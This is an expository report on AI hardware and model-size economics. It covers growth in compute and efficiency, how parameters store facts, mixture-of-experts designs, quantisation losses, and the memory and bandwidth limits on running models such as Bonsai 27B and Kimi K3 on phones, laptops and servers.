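### Growth, prices and efficiency

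The record for computing at one site has grown 3.3-fold a year and the record for power 2.3-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. This implies that the computing per watt delivered by the chips at these sites has grown about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI expects a pause next, because it knows of no site that will be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027. Two planned sites, at Cedar Rapids in Iowa and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, should then reach about 3.5 million H100 equivalents or more around the start of 2028.

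The total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. Perhaps only 16 million of these were running, because chips take a few months to install. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100 equivalents of the TPUs it makes for Google, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

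Training compute has been growing fivefold a year, faster than the world's supply of chips. The largest developers can sustain this pace for a while by taking a bigger share of the supply. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that together hold 20% of the world's AI computing quadruple their computing each year while the world total triples. Their share reaches about 80% within five years, and after that they can't grow faster than the industry.

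Epoch AI calculates from chip sales and prices that computing power per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. Nearly all of the gain came with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, and then computing power per dollar roughly doubled in a year. A forecast based on a short period could therefore be far too low or far too high, depending on whether the period included a switch between chip generations. Since the early 2010s, computing power per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years, or grown by 32% a year, which is probably the safer figure for a long forecast.

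Estimates of the growth in computing per watt range from 29% to 41% a year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years, or 41% a year. Epoch's 2026 overview repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which is 29% a year. The same overview reports that Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computing per watt as the A100 of 2020, or 32% a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 34% for whole systems.

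Because performance per dollar and performance per watt have improved at roughly the same rate, a dollar's worth of chips still needs about as much electricity as before. Companies that double their spending on chips therefore need about twice as much additional power, even though newer chips are more efficient.

### Hardware for training and hardware for users

A site that trains one enormous model looks the same in satellite images as a site that serves a modest model to a hundred million people. The size of a site limits how large a model its owner could train there in a given time. We can't tell whether capable AI needs that much hardware without knowing how the owner uses the site.

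The best recent evidence is Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of that, down from 44% a year earlier, free use of Claude took up to another 7%, and at least 66% went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. These are shares of spending, and the shares of chips may differ. Anthropic also said that customers wanted more computing than it had, so it might have given them a larger share if it had had more chips.

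OpenAI split its computing about evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). R&D's share was larger in 2024. If final training runs took a tenth of R&D computing in 2025, as they did in 2024, they used about 5% of the company's total computing.

Much of the world's AI hardware is not used for frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing used less than half of the world total at the end of 2025. Google says that about half of its computing for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which includes business customers' use of Gemini. Outside estimates for mid-2025 suggest that about half of Meta's went to the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Total construction is therefore weak evidence of how much hardware a frontier model needs. Anthropic's figures are better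 evidence because they cover one developer and count its customers' use separately.

### Where these estimates go wrong

The largest errors come from assuming that a company uses all its chips for one training run. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 (range 1.25 to 2.2 million). Together they could have performed about 10²⁸ FLOP in 90 days, about 20 times the training compute of Grok 4. A 90-day run using 5% of them would have reached 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

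A single site's capacity can also overstate the computing available for one training run, because several companies may share the site. Meta and Microsoft are both main tenants of the third-largest operating data centre in the United States, which has 921 megawatts in 16 buildings near Richmond, Virginia, according to Cleanview's *The Third-Largest Data Center in America*. A site's capacity can also understate the computing available, since a developer with fast enough links between sites can spread one run over several of them.

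Announcements often count unbuilt capacity. OpenAI said in 2026 that it had reached 10 gigawatts of computing capacity in the United States, but it had contracted 3 of those gigawatts in the previous 90 days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in operation. Even for a finished site, the figure may or may not include cooling, which adds 20% to 50%, and it may be a maximum. Average use is typically 60% to 80% of capacity.

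Chip specifications are also easy to misread. Nvidia usually advertises speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips some multiplications. Most training can't use it, so the advertised speed is twice the useful one. The name GB200 can mean a module with two processors or just one of those processors. When a company reports "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips", it usually means 50,000 processors, but a reader could take it to mean 50,000 modules, or even 50,000 racks of 72 processors each. Someone who uses the sparsity figure and also mistakes the processor count for a module count will overestimate the cluster's computing power fourfold.

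## Estimating how many parameters a model needs

A model's parameters both store facts and carry out computations. After the words "the capital of France is", some parameters respond to the combination of "capital" and "France" and make "Paris" a more likely prediction. Others perform computations that stored facts couldn't replace, such as matching opening and closing brackets in a computer program. The finished model has no labels showing which parameters do which job, and many probably do both.

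Researchers can estimate the parameters a model needs for storing facts separately from those it needs for reasoning. They can measure facts in bits, which gives a minimum size for any model that has to store them. Nobody has a comparable unit for reasoning, so researchers estimate its share by comparing models.

### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge models store per parameter by training them from scratch on short biographies of as many as 20 million invented people. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. Because these details were random, a model could not work out one from another and had to store them all. A birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities contains log₂ 67,200, or about 16, bits of information, and all the details together contain about 47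 bits per person. From each model's accuracy, they calculated the minimum number of bits it must have stored and divided that by its parameter count.

The answer was about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of model sizes and designs, as long as each fact came up about 1,000 times in training. A model with 4 billion parameters can therefore hold

4 × 10⁹ × 2 = 8 × 10⁹ bits,

or 1 gigabyte of facts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters would be enough for the contents of English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

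Real models fall short of this ceiling because much of their training text is useless and many facts are rare. Suppose a model has to hold 100 million facts of 20 bits each, or 2 billion bits. The parameters it needs depend heavily on the training text:

| Training text | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact 1,000 times, no junk | 2 | 1 billion |
| Each fact 100 times, no junk | 1 | 2 billion |
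| Each fact 100 times, seven-eighths junk, useful text labelled | 0.5 | 4 billion |
| Each fact 100 times, seven-eighths junk | 0.05 | 40 billion |

The label can be as simple as a website's name at the start of each useful page. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) cites a much more pessimistic 2024 estimate that storing every fact in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters.

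Quantisation can also lower the ceiling. When Allen-Zhu and Li quantised their models after training, they found no loss at 8 bits per parameter, but at 4 bits the capacity fell to 0.7 bits per parameter. Going from 8 bits to 4 therefore shrinks the 4-billion-parameter model from 4 GB to 2 GB, and the facts it can store from 1 GB to 0.35 GB. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on two open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes rounding the experts' parameters to 4 bits during the later stages of training, which probably loses less capacity because the model can adapt to the rounding.

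Later tests found different capacities per parameter. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings and measured 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for a family of very small networks that had to memorise random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, small sets of parameters added to a finished model, and found at least 2 bits per parameter in the best case. These experiments measure somewhat different things, since repeating a random string differs from answering a question about a person. Their results imply a capacity of 0.4 to 1.8 GB for a 4-billion-parameter model.

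### Total and active parameters

In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token uses every parameter. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the largest block in most layers with many smaller blocks, called experts. When a token reaches such a layer, a small component called the router scores every expert. The layer sends the token to the few experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. Training sets the router's parameters along with all the others, so nobody assigns subjects to experts.

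Kimi K3 has 896 experts in each of these layers, and the router picks 16 of them, according to *GC-MoE K3* (2026). Each expert consists of three grids of 3,584 by 3,072 parameters, about 33 million in all. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives the number of layers as 93. If all of them have this design, the experts hold

33 × 10⁶ × 896 × 93 ≈ 2.75 × 10¹² parameters,

which is nearly the whole model. The 16 that a token uses in each layer hold

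33 × 10⁶ × 16 × 93 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁰.

The other 55 billion or so of Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters are in parts that every token uses, such as attention and two shared experts in each layer.

Total parameters determine how much memory a model needs, which for Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware. Active parameters determine how much computation each token takes. A developer can raise one without the other. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), increasing the South Korean model's experts per layer from 192 to 256 brought its total to 688 billion parameters, while the active count stayed at 33 billion. The active count can also vary within a single model, as in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), where the model uses 8 billion parameters per token to process a prompt and 16 billion to generate text.

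The number of facts a model can store depends mostly on its total parameters. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, a model with 32 experts used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token, but its capacity for facts was only 1.3 times lower than that of a dense model of the same total size. Bojie Li found the same pattern in 41 real mixture-of-experts models, where total parameters explained 67% of the variation in factual scores and active parameters explained 41%.

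### Training past the compute-optimal point

To make a model cheaper to run, developers often train a smaller one on more data than the Chinchilla ratio recommends. The scaling law shows how much extra training it takes to reach the same loss. In the 2023 refit, both exponents are 0.353, and at the best division the parameter term and the data term are equal. A model with n times the best number of parameters reaches the same loss with d times the data, where

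n^(−0.353) + d^(−0.353) = 2.

Solving for d gives the following, with the compute-optimal model as 1:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Compute per token in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1/2 |
| 1/3 | 6.2 | 2.1 | 1/3 |
| 1/4 | 17 | 4.2 | 1/4 |

Halving a model from its compute-optimal size adds little training compute, but each further cut adds much more. Below about a seventh of the compute-optimal size, no amount of data is enough to reach the target loss, because the parameter term alone exceeds the target.

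Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. A model with 35 billion parameters needs 3.5 trillion training tokens to match it, which adds 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP to the training. The smaller model then uses 7 × 10¹⁰ fewer FLOP on every token it processes, so it makes up for the extra training compute after about 2.1 trillion tokens. A million people using 10,000 tokens each per day would reach that total in seven months. The smaller model also needs half the memory, and reinforcement learning on it takes less compute.

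Developers now go far beyond this example. DeepSeek trained V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and 13 billion active, on 32 trillion tokens, or about 2,500 tokens per active parameter and 113 per total parameter. It trained the larger V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and 49 billion active, on 33 trillion tokens, or about 670 per active parameter and 21 per total parameter. The table is only a rough guide at such ratios, because researchers fitted the formula to dense models trained on much less data per parameter.

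Longer training also helps a model fill its capacity for facts, as the increase from 100 to 1,000 repetitions shows. Once that capacity is full, the model can store more facts only if it has more parameters.

### Model sizes since GPT-3

Published parameter counts rose quickly, then became scarce when the leading American companies stopped releasing them. The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-4o below are estimates that OpenAI has not confirmed.

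| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 1.8 trillion (estimate) | unpublished |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | about 200 billion (estimate) | unpublished |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 33 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2026 | 2.4 trillion | not known |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.78 trillion | 104 billion |

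*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) lists GShard, an early mixture-of-experts model from Google, at over 600 billion parameters in 2020, which makes it larger than GPT-3, released the same year. Allen-Zhu and Li mention only rumours that GPT-4 has more than a trillion parameters. Pixelbrix's *Karpathy in 2026* gives 1.8 trillion for GPT-4 and 200 billion for GPT-4o, but it is a set of unsigned notes and therefore weak evidence.

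If these estimates are roughly right, OpenAI's main model shrank about ninefold in a little over a year. In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke points to a similar hint about Anthropic, an unsourced aside in a Microsoft paper that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 175 billion parameters, the same as GPT-3. Longer training and distillation could explain the shrinkage.

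Open-weight models then grew past a trillion parameters. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max a few days later. Nearly all of the growth is in parameters that are inactive for any given token. Kimi K3 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses 40% fewer for each token, so it needs far more memory but somewhat less arithmetic per token.

Bojie Li has tried to estimate the size of closed models from their scores on a test of factual knowledge. Its 1,400 questions, on facts such as the year a minor museum opened, span seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, scores rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. From this relationship, Li estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters (90% range 1.5 to 15 trillion) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5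 about 3.5 trillion (1.1 to 11 trillion).

Even these ranges may be too narrow. Only two of the open models used to fit the line have more than about a trillion parameters, and the method underestimates the size of models that decline to answer. It estimates about 1.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 but only 236 billion for the later Opus 4.8, a difference Li attributes to more frequent refusals. He also dropped questions that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong, which makes scores appear to track size more closely. But scores on SimpleQA, a separate test of short factual questions, track size almost as closely in the ten models for which he had them.

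### A small core that looks things up

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thinks most of a large model's parameters store knowledge instead of helping it solve problems. *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* quotes him proposing a "cognitive core", a model of a few billion parameters that gives up encyclopaedic knowledge to keep as much problem-solving ability as possible. It would look up facts when it needed them. Pixelbrix reports that he thinks a model with about a billion parameters could be enough, given very good training data. If he is right, a phone would easily have enough memory for reasoning.

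Goedecke doubts that reasoning separates so cleanly from facts. People learn techniques from concrete examples, so a model without those examples might lack the techniques too. Good reasoning may also depend on broad concepts that only a large network has room for. Lookup is also limited because a model is unlikely to search for a theorem if it hasn't stored the fact that the theorem exists.

DeepSeek's models allow a fairly good comparison, because one developer trained and tested them within a few months. These are scores after pretraining, before reinforcement learning:

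| Test | V4 Flash (284 billion) | V4.1 Flash (552 billion, plus a lookup table) | V4 Pro (1.6 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts (SimpleQA Verified) | 30.1 | 42.3 | 55.2 |
| Reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 86.9 | 86.1 | 87.5 |
| Harder reasoning (BIG-Bench Extra Hard) | 25.4 | 27.2 | 29.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 69.5 | 79.4 | 76.8 |

Factual scores follow total size closely. V4.1 Flash, the newest of the three, beats V4 Pro at programming with about a third of the parameters, but it still scores 13 points lower on facts. All three models score close to 87 on the easier reasoning test, so that test does little to distinguish them. The larger models do better on the harder version, though by much less than on facts.

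Bojie Li's data show the same split over time. Among open models of equal size, factual accuracy rose by 0.13 points a month from late 2023 to mid-2026, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by about 2 points a month. Better methods have been reducing the number of parameters needed for reasoning, but not for recalling facts.

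Experiments that edit a model's weights also support a partial separation between factual recall and reasoning. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) describes removing the parts of a model's weights most associated with memorised text. The model got worse at recalling facts but kept its general logical reasoning and its ability to find facts in a text it was given. It also got worse at arithmetic, which suggests that some apparent reasoning relies on narrow, specialised structures similar to those that store facts.

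Some researchers have tried to build models with few facts from the start. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymised text. One with 3 billion parameters answered 4% of one set of factual questions from memory, against 40% for a normal model. When given a text to read, these models were better at judging how likely their answers were to be right. *HRM-Text* (2026) describes a small model that did well on mathematics after training on only 40 billion different tokens, and recommends pairing a compact reasoning model with a separate store of facts.

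DeepSeek has built a version of that store into the model itself. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a large table indexed by the last few tokens of text. Because the text alone determines which entries the model will need, the computer can fetch them from ordinary memory, which is cheaper than the accelerator's own, while the accelerator works on earlier layers. A table of 100 billion parameters slowed the model by less than 3%. In a comparison of two 27-billion-parameter models with equal computing per token, the one with a table scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 5 points higher on BIG-Bench Hard. The researchers attribute this to the early layers no longer having to reconstruct common names and phrases, which leaves more of the network for reasoning.

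Looking things up works only if a model can detect when it lacks an answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025, are strong at mathematics and programming. But according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*, the version with about 20 billion parameters answered only 6.7% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and the version with about 120 billion answered 16.8%. When the models lacked an answer, they almost always made one up. A model can get better at not guessing without storing more facts. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that a model with 375 billion parameters answered fewer factual questions correctly than three closed models but was much better at not guessing.

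K2-Horizon comes close to the closed models on many tasks that use software tools, but clearly trails them on expert-level science. DeepSeek reports a similar gap for V4.1 Flash on scientific work that needs specialist knowledge. Both results fit Goedecke's objection, although the larger models may also have had better training. A small core therefore looks most promising for work where the relevant documents are available, and least promising for research. Even these models have hundreds of billions of parameters, far more than the few billion Karpathy has in mind.

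Karpathy expected large models to come first. In a July 2024 post quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, he argued that ordinary training text mixes examples of thinking with facts, so developers need large models to rewrite it into better training material for small ones. On that view, a model small enough to run on a phone would still depend on a data centre for its training data.

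## Working out what hardware one running copy needs

Two short calculations show whether a machine can run a given model and how fast. The first is for memory:

memory = parameters × bits per parameter / 8 + working memory

A model with 27 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes 27 × 10⁹ × 16 / 8 bytes, or 54 GB, where dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes. At 1.125 bits per parameter, it takes 3.8 GB. The parameter count includes all parameters, even the inactive ones in a mixture-of-experts model.

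Working memory has a roughly fixed part, for the software and intermediate results, and a part that grows with the text. The growing part, called the KV cache, holds numbers for each token the model has read or written, so that attention does not have to recompute them for every new token. PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf*, the page for one compressed version of Qwen3.6 27B, reports that the parameters took 7.15 GB, while peak memory was 8.4 GB with 4,000 tokens of text and 14.7 GB with 100,000. Each token therefore adds about 65 kilobytes, and the fixed part is about 1 GB.

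The model's cache takes only 6.5 GB for 100,000 tokens because just 16 of its 64 layers keep a cache that grows with the text. If all 64 did, it would take 26 GB. Storing the cache at 4 bits instead of 16 makes it another four times smaller. On an iPhone that gives an app 6 GB, the 3.9 GB version of the model and 1 GB of overhead leave room for about 15,000 tokens, or 60,000 with a 4-bit cache.

### The speed limit for one user

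Because a chip has to reread the active parameters for every token it writes, memory bandwidth caps the speed, as Sukthanker and Cameron explain in *ThinkBit* (2026), a Microsoft study of 2-bit models:

top speed = memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

For a dense 27-billion-parameter model, this gives the following limits in tokens per second, ignoring the cache:

| Chip | Bandwidth | 16 bits (54 GB) | 1.125 bits (3.8 GB) |
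|---|---|---|---|
| Phone (iPhone 16 Pro) | 60 GB/s | does not fit | 16 |
| Laptop (Apple M4 Max) | 546 GB/s | 10 | 144 |
| One server chip (Nvidia B200) | 8,000 GB/s | 148 | 2,100 |

The bandwidths come from *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025). One of the paper's tests supports the formula. A model with 4 billion parameters took 10.5 times as long per question on the phone as on the M4 Max (36.8 seconds versus 3.5), close to the ratio of 9.1 that the bandwidths predict.

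Real speeds are lower than the limit, and the gap is widest on the fastest chips. PrismML measured 11 tokens per second for its 1-bit model on an iPhone 17 Pro. On an Nvidia H100, which reads about 3,350 GB per second, the limit would be around 860 tokens per second, but the model reached 105. A version almost twice as large reached 98. PrismML explains that with a single user, an H100 spends most of its time starting and coordinating calculations, so reading fewer bytes hardly increases the speed.

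Reading a prompt is faster than writing an answer, because the chip can process many prompt tokens each time it loads the parameters. A laptop with Apple's M5 Pro chip read 393 tokens per second and wrote 26. It would still need almost a minute to read a 20,000-token document.

Speculative decoding applies the same idea to writing. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those it accepts. On Kimi K3, this raised the speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens per second, according to vLLM. The large model accepted about 4.7 tokens per pass in programming, but only 2.6 in creative writing, where the next word is harder to guess. PrismML's model sped up only 1.34-fold on an H100, and on Apple's chips the method does not yet give a net benefit.

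### How quantisation works, and where it does damage

Quantisation replaces each parameter with a small whole number and gives each group of parameters a shared scale. For example, with a scale of 0.3, the computer stores the parameters 0.29, −0.04 and −0.33 as 1, 0 and −1, and later reads them back as 0.3, 0 and −0.3. PrismML uses one 16-bit scale for each group of 128 parameters, which adds 16/128, or 0.125, bits per parameter. A parameter with two possible values needs 1 bit, which brings the total to 1.125 bits. A parameter with three possible values, as in a "ternary" model, needs log₂ 3, or about 1.585, bits, which brings the total to about 1.71.

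The simplest method is to round every parameter to the nearest allowed value. A better one rounds a few parameters at a time and adjusts the rest to compensate for the error so far. Developers can also train the rounded model to imitate the original, or give more bits to the layers where rounding does the most harm. Sukthanker and Cameron combined all three improvements.

File size is a safer guide than labels such as "2-bit", which often understate how large a compressed model is. A widely used "2-bit" version of Qwen3.6 27B averages 2.8 bits per parameter, and a "4-bit" one averages 5.2. PrismML's ternary model should take 5.9 GB but takes 7.2 GB, because current software stores each three-valued parameter in 2 bits.

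Reducing a model's precision to as low as about 4 bits lowers its benchmark scores only slightly. PrismML found that the "4-bit" version averaged 84.99 over 15 benchmarks, against 85.07 for the original. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found a somewhat larger loss in eight smaller models, about 2.5 percentage points for each halving from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4. They recommend a larger model at 4 bits over a smaller one at 16. But in their example, which compares two models that need similar amounts of memory, a 14-billion-parameter model at 4 bits scored 49.0% and a 4-billion-parameter model at 16 bits scored 48.5%, a difference too small to choose between them.

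Compressing a model below 3 bits per weight with ordinary methods can ruin long reasoning while leaving short answers almost intact. The "2-bit" version of Qwen3.6 27B scored 88.9 on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 93.4 for the original. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, it fell from 93.3 to 57.5. Sukthanker and Cameron saw the same pattern in a model with 1.7 billion parameters when they left out parts of their method. The average on seven standard tests stayed within about a point, but the score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 43 to as low as 28. Long reasoning is more fragile because it can fail at any of thousands of tokens, while a multiple-choice test checks a single choice, so a quick trial of a heavily compressed model can be misleading.

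Careful compression methods lower scores much less. Sukthanker and Cameron cut a 14-billion-parameter model from 29.5 GB to 3.74 GB, and its score on the same mathematics problems fell only from 97.5 to 94.8.

Compressing a model can also make it lose stored facts. *RoleQ* (2026) describes a ternary conversion of an 8-billion-parameter model that took less than ten hours of computing on A100 chips. The model's score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 76.8 to 62.8 at 2.16 bits and to 47.6 at 1.59 bits. With competing methods, it scored between 26 and 35, where guessing would score 25.

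### Bonsai 27B

PrismML released its compressed versions of Qwen3.6 27B in July 2026 under the name Bonsai 27B. The ternary version is for laptops and the 1-bit version for phones. These are PrismML's own scores:

| Skill | Original (54 GB) | Ternary (5.9 GB) | 1-bit (3.9 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 |
| Programming | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 |
| Tool use | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 |
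| Instruction following | 78.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 |
| Vision | 72.6 | 65.2 | 59.6 |
| All 15 benchmarks | 85.0 | 80.5 | 76.1 |

PrismML describes this as keeping 95% and 90% of the original's performance. The loss looks larger when failures are counted. The 1-bit model fails 34% of the tool-use tests, compared with 20% for the original, and an agent may call tools hundreds of times in one job. PrismML says the ternary version is not yet strong at long programming jobs across many files. The 1-bit model still beats the conventional "2-bit" version, which averages 72.7 and takes up 9.4 GB.

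Battery life also limits what a model can do on a phone. The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model* reports that PrismML got about 672 tokens from 1% of an iPhone's charge, and that the chip slowed slightly after just over five minutes. At 11 tokens per second, an answer that takes 10,000 tokens of reasoning would use about 15 minutes and 15% of the battery. The model fits on the phone but is practical there only for fairly short answers.

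### Independent tests on phones and laptops

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026) reports tests of 41 small models, all at 4 bits or fewer, and 33 of them ran on an iPhone 17 Pro. Each model's score is its average on five tests covering tool use, instruction following, factual knowledge, science and mathematics. Liquid AI, which makes some of the models, ran the speed tests, but Artificial Analysis checked the method and measured the scores itself.

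With 16,000 tokens of context, two models with about 3 billion parameters tied for first place at 63 points. Two models with 9 billion scored 62 and 61, partly because one of them reached the token limit on 29% of its attempts. Artificial Analysis then allowed each model only as many tokens as it could write in one minute on the phone:

| Model | 16,000-token limit | One-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
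| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 63 | 18 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 63 | 38 |
| Qwen3.5 9B (reasoning) | 61 | 14 |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 58 | 47 |

Nanbeige4.2-3B writes 14 tokens per second, so it ran out of time after about 850 tokens, before finishing most of its reasoning. As the speed formula would suggest, LFM2.5-8B-A1B came first because it has 8 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token. The best model for a phone therefore depends on how long its owner will wait.

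Some of the phone models did well on hard questions, scoring up to 79% on graduate-level science. All of them did poorly on factual questions, and the best model answered 15% correctly. Artificial Analysis left out long, multi-step agent tasks because models of this size score close to zero on them.

Researchers at Stanford University and the company Together AI released *Intelligence per Watt* in November 2025 and later revised it. The paper covers larger machines and defines intelligence per watt as a model's accuracy divided by its average power draw. The researchers ran more than 20 models with up to 20 billion active parameters on eight kinds of chip. They used about a million questions, half of them real ChatGPT prompts and most of the rest reasoning problems. For the ChatGPT prompts, an AI judge compared each answer with one from a much larger open model, and the researchers counted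 a win or a tie as a success.

For 88.7% of the questions, at least one of the small models succeeded. Reaching that figure in practice would require knowing in advance which of the 20 or more models will get each question right. The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, succeeded on 71.3%, up from 23.2% for the best local model of 2023. It has about 120 billion parameters in total, so "local" here means a computer with a lot of memory, such as a Mac with 128 GB. Results also varied by subject and type of task. In architecture and engineering, the small models together handled 99% of the chat prompts but only about 41% of the reasoning problems.

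Intelligence per watt rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7. This measure makes slow chips look better because it doesn't account for how long an answer takes. In the study's measurements, with the same small model, a phone did about seven times better than an M4 Max per watt, but only twice as well per unit of energy. On larger models, a B200 got 1.6 to 2.3 times as many correct answers as the M4 Max from the same energy, even with one question at a time.

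Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tested the same model on 80 tasks that an agent carries out through a computer's command line. It completed 37.5% of them on a Mac with an M4 Max chip and 39.7% on a server with eight H100s, a difference too small to be meaningful with so few tasks. So once the model fitted into its memory, the Mac did the work about as well as the server, but it took 11 times as long and used almost three times the energy.

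### Kimi K3

Kimi K3's file is 1,561 GB, even though most of its parameters are already stored at about 4 bits each. That is slightly too big for eight B200 chips, which have 192 GB each, or 1,536 GB in total, so vLLM specifies at least 16. The cloud provider Hyperstack ran the model on 32 H100s, an older chip, which together cost $64 an hour, or about $47,000 a month. At 1.125 bits per parameter, the model would still need about 390 GB, three times the memory of a top laptop, and nobody knows how much of its ability it would keep.

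Those are minimum requirements for one copy. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 needs several servers to handle production traffic, according to its official serving recipe. Mozilla described the model as open but "not runnable by most who hold it", as quoted by Tom's Hardware. Most people who want to use it have to rent hardware or pay a company that runs it.

Adding chips also increases speed by less than their total bandwidth suggests. The file size implies that the experts are stored at about 4 bits and the rest of the model at 16, so each token requires reading roughly 140 GB. Sixteen chips at 8,000 GB per second each could do that about 900 times a second, but vLLM measured 118 tokens per second without speculative decoding. Much of the difference probably comes from the chips having to exchange results in every layer.

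### Why shared machines are cheaper per token

When a chip serves one user, its arithmetic units are idle most of the time. For the 27-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, a B200 takes 6.75 milliseconds to read the parameters but only about 0.02 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. The chip can use the same read to generate tokens for many other users, which engineers call batching. In principle, about 300 users could share each read before arithmetic became the bottleneck.

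Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that running a model with 8 billion parameters on a B200 took 6,449 joules per question when the chip handled one question at a time, and 548 when it handled 64 together. The chip's power rose from 255 to 883 watts, so it must have answered about 40 times as many questions per hour. For gpt-oss-120b, the energy per question fell almost 20-fold.

Mixture-of-experts models need even more users to run efficiently, because different tokens use different experts. When Kimi K3 generates text for 56 users at once, each of the 896 experts in a layer processes just one token on average, but the chips still have to read most of the experts' parameters. With hundreds of simultaneous users, each read would serve many more tokens.

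Memory limits how many users can share a chip, since each user needs a separate cache. After loading the 54 GB model, a B200 has 138 GB left, enough for about 20 users with 100,000 tokens of text each. Operators also have to choose between speed for each user and total output. According to vLLM, splitting every layer across the chips gives each user a fast answer but leaves less room for caches, while spreading the experts over many chips serves more users but can slow each user's answer.

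Suppose a cluster costs $64 an hour and writes 100 tokens per second for its only user. It produces 360,000 tokens an hour, at $178 per million. If the same cluster can write 10,000 tokens per second for many users, the price falls to $1.78 per million. Someone with a private cluster who needs 100,000 tokens a day would also pay for all 24 hours while using the cluster for only 17 minutes.

This comparison doesn't apply to a laptop or phone that its owner has already bought, where an extra token costs only electricity. Local models also work offline and keep private data on the device. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day of 80 million questions, with software sending the easier ones to small models on Macs and the rest to a 235-billion-parameter model in a data centre. When the software chose correctly 80% of the time, this used 64% less energy than sending every question to the large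 model. Most of the saving came from using smaller models, and a data centre could use even less energy by running those same models in batches.

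## Adding the computing spent on reasoning and parallel copies

Even on hardware that runs a model well, the results depend on how much test-time compute it gets. A developer can spend this on longer reasoning, on repeated attempts with a checker to pick out a correct one, or on teams of agents that use software tools and send one another messages. In each case the cost follows the rule for inference:

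FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

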